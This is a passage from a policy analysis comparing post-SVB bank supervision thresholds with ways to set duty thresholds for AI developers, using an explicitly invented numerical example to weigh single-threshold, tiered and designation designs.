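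People still dispute how much the exemption mattered. The law firm Davis Polk reads a separate report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general as blaming the new thresholds for weaker supervision only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, critics of the changes read both official reports as faulting the 2019 rule. The Federal Reserve has since begun another review, and its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the original as rushed and limited in scope. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve also plans to raise its thresholds again.

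### Where the comparison with AI fails

A bank's assets are at least a rough measure of how much damage its failure could do, while an AI developer's revenue is a much worse measure of how dangerous its models are. If policymakers could set a threshold that misclassified SVB, whose accounts regulators had examined for years, similar mistakes about AI developers should be more common.

The mistakes could also do more harm. The government protected SVB's depositors within days, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo an epidemic. On the other hand, SVB's failure was dangerous partly because frightened depositors might have fled other banks too. A small AI developer's bankruptcy would not normally set off anything similar, so regulators need to worry much less about its finances than about what its models can do.

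Crossing the regulatory threshold also matters less in AI than in banking, because large banks have to meet numerical standards, while SB 53 lets developers set their own. Moving a careless developer into California's upper tier might therefore change its conduct less than the old rules would have changed SVB's.

### Three designs

A legislature that favors concentrating duties on the most influential developers must still decide how to treat the rest. It could exempt all developers below a single high threshold, or create several tiers with duties that rise gradually. It could also set a high threshold and let a regulator designate dangerous developers below it, as the EU can designate models below its own threshold.

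All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AI development causes 100 units of expected harm a year, 80 of them from five large developers. Of the 100 smaller developers, two unusually capable ones account for 12 units, 18 medium-sized ones for 6, and the remaining 80 for 2. Full duties cost a developer $2 million a year and halve its harm. Medium duties cost $500,000 and cut harm by a quarter, and light duties cost $50,000 and cut it by a tenth.

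| Design | Developers with duties | Yearly cost to developers | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties for everyone | 105 | $210 million | 50 |
| Single high threshold | 5 | $10 million | 60 |
| Three tiers (5 full, 20 medium, 80 light) | 105 | $24 million | 55.3 |
| High threshold, and the regulator designates both capable developers | 7 | $14 million | 54 |
| The same, with light duties for the other 98 | 105 | $18.9 million | 53.2 |

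Full duties for the five large developers cost $250,000 per unit of harm prevented. Extending them to the other 100 costs $20 million per unit, 80 times as much. This difference supports concentrating duties on the large developers, whether or not the smaller ones imitate them.

A single threshold is the easiest to administer, because every developer can tell whether it is covered and the regulator has to monitor only five companies. But it exempts the two capable small developers until they grow or the legislature changes the law.

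Tiers cover those two without anyone having to identify them, and obligations rise in smaller steps. But tiers also create more boundaries to argue about. The Federal Reserve's review found that its tiered approach had made supervision more complex.

Designation does better than tiers in this example, but only if the regulator finds both capable developers. If it finds one, 57 units of harm remain, and if it finds neither, the result is the same as with a single threshold. SVB is a discouraging precedent because its supervisors rated its management satisfactory and its liquidity strong through 2021, so they would have been unlikely to single it out as dangerous.

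Bank regulators are nevertheless moving towards this design. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its strictest risk-management standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. The Office could still apply the standards to smaller banks with complex or risky operations.

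For AI, the last row of the table looks best. Light duties for everyone, mainly incident reports and protection for staff who raise concerns, would give the regulator some chance of finding the dangerous small developers. Investors will dislike not knowing whether the regulator will designate a start-up. The law could reduce that uncertainty by listing the grounds for designation and giving developers time to comply, though allowing months would be safer than allowing years, as SVB had.
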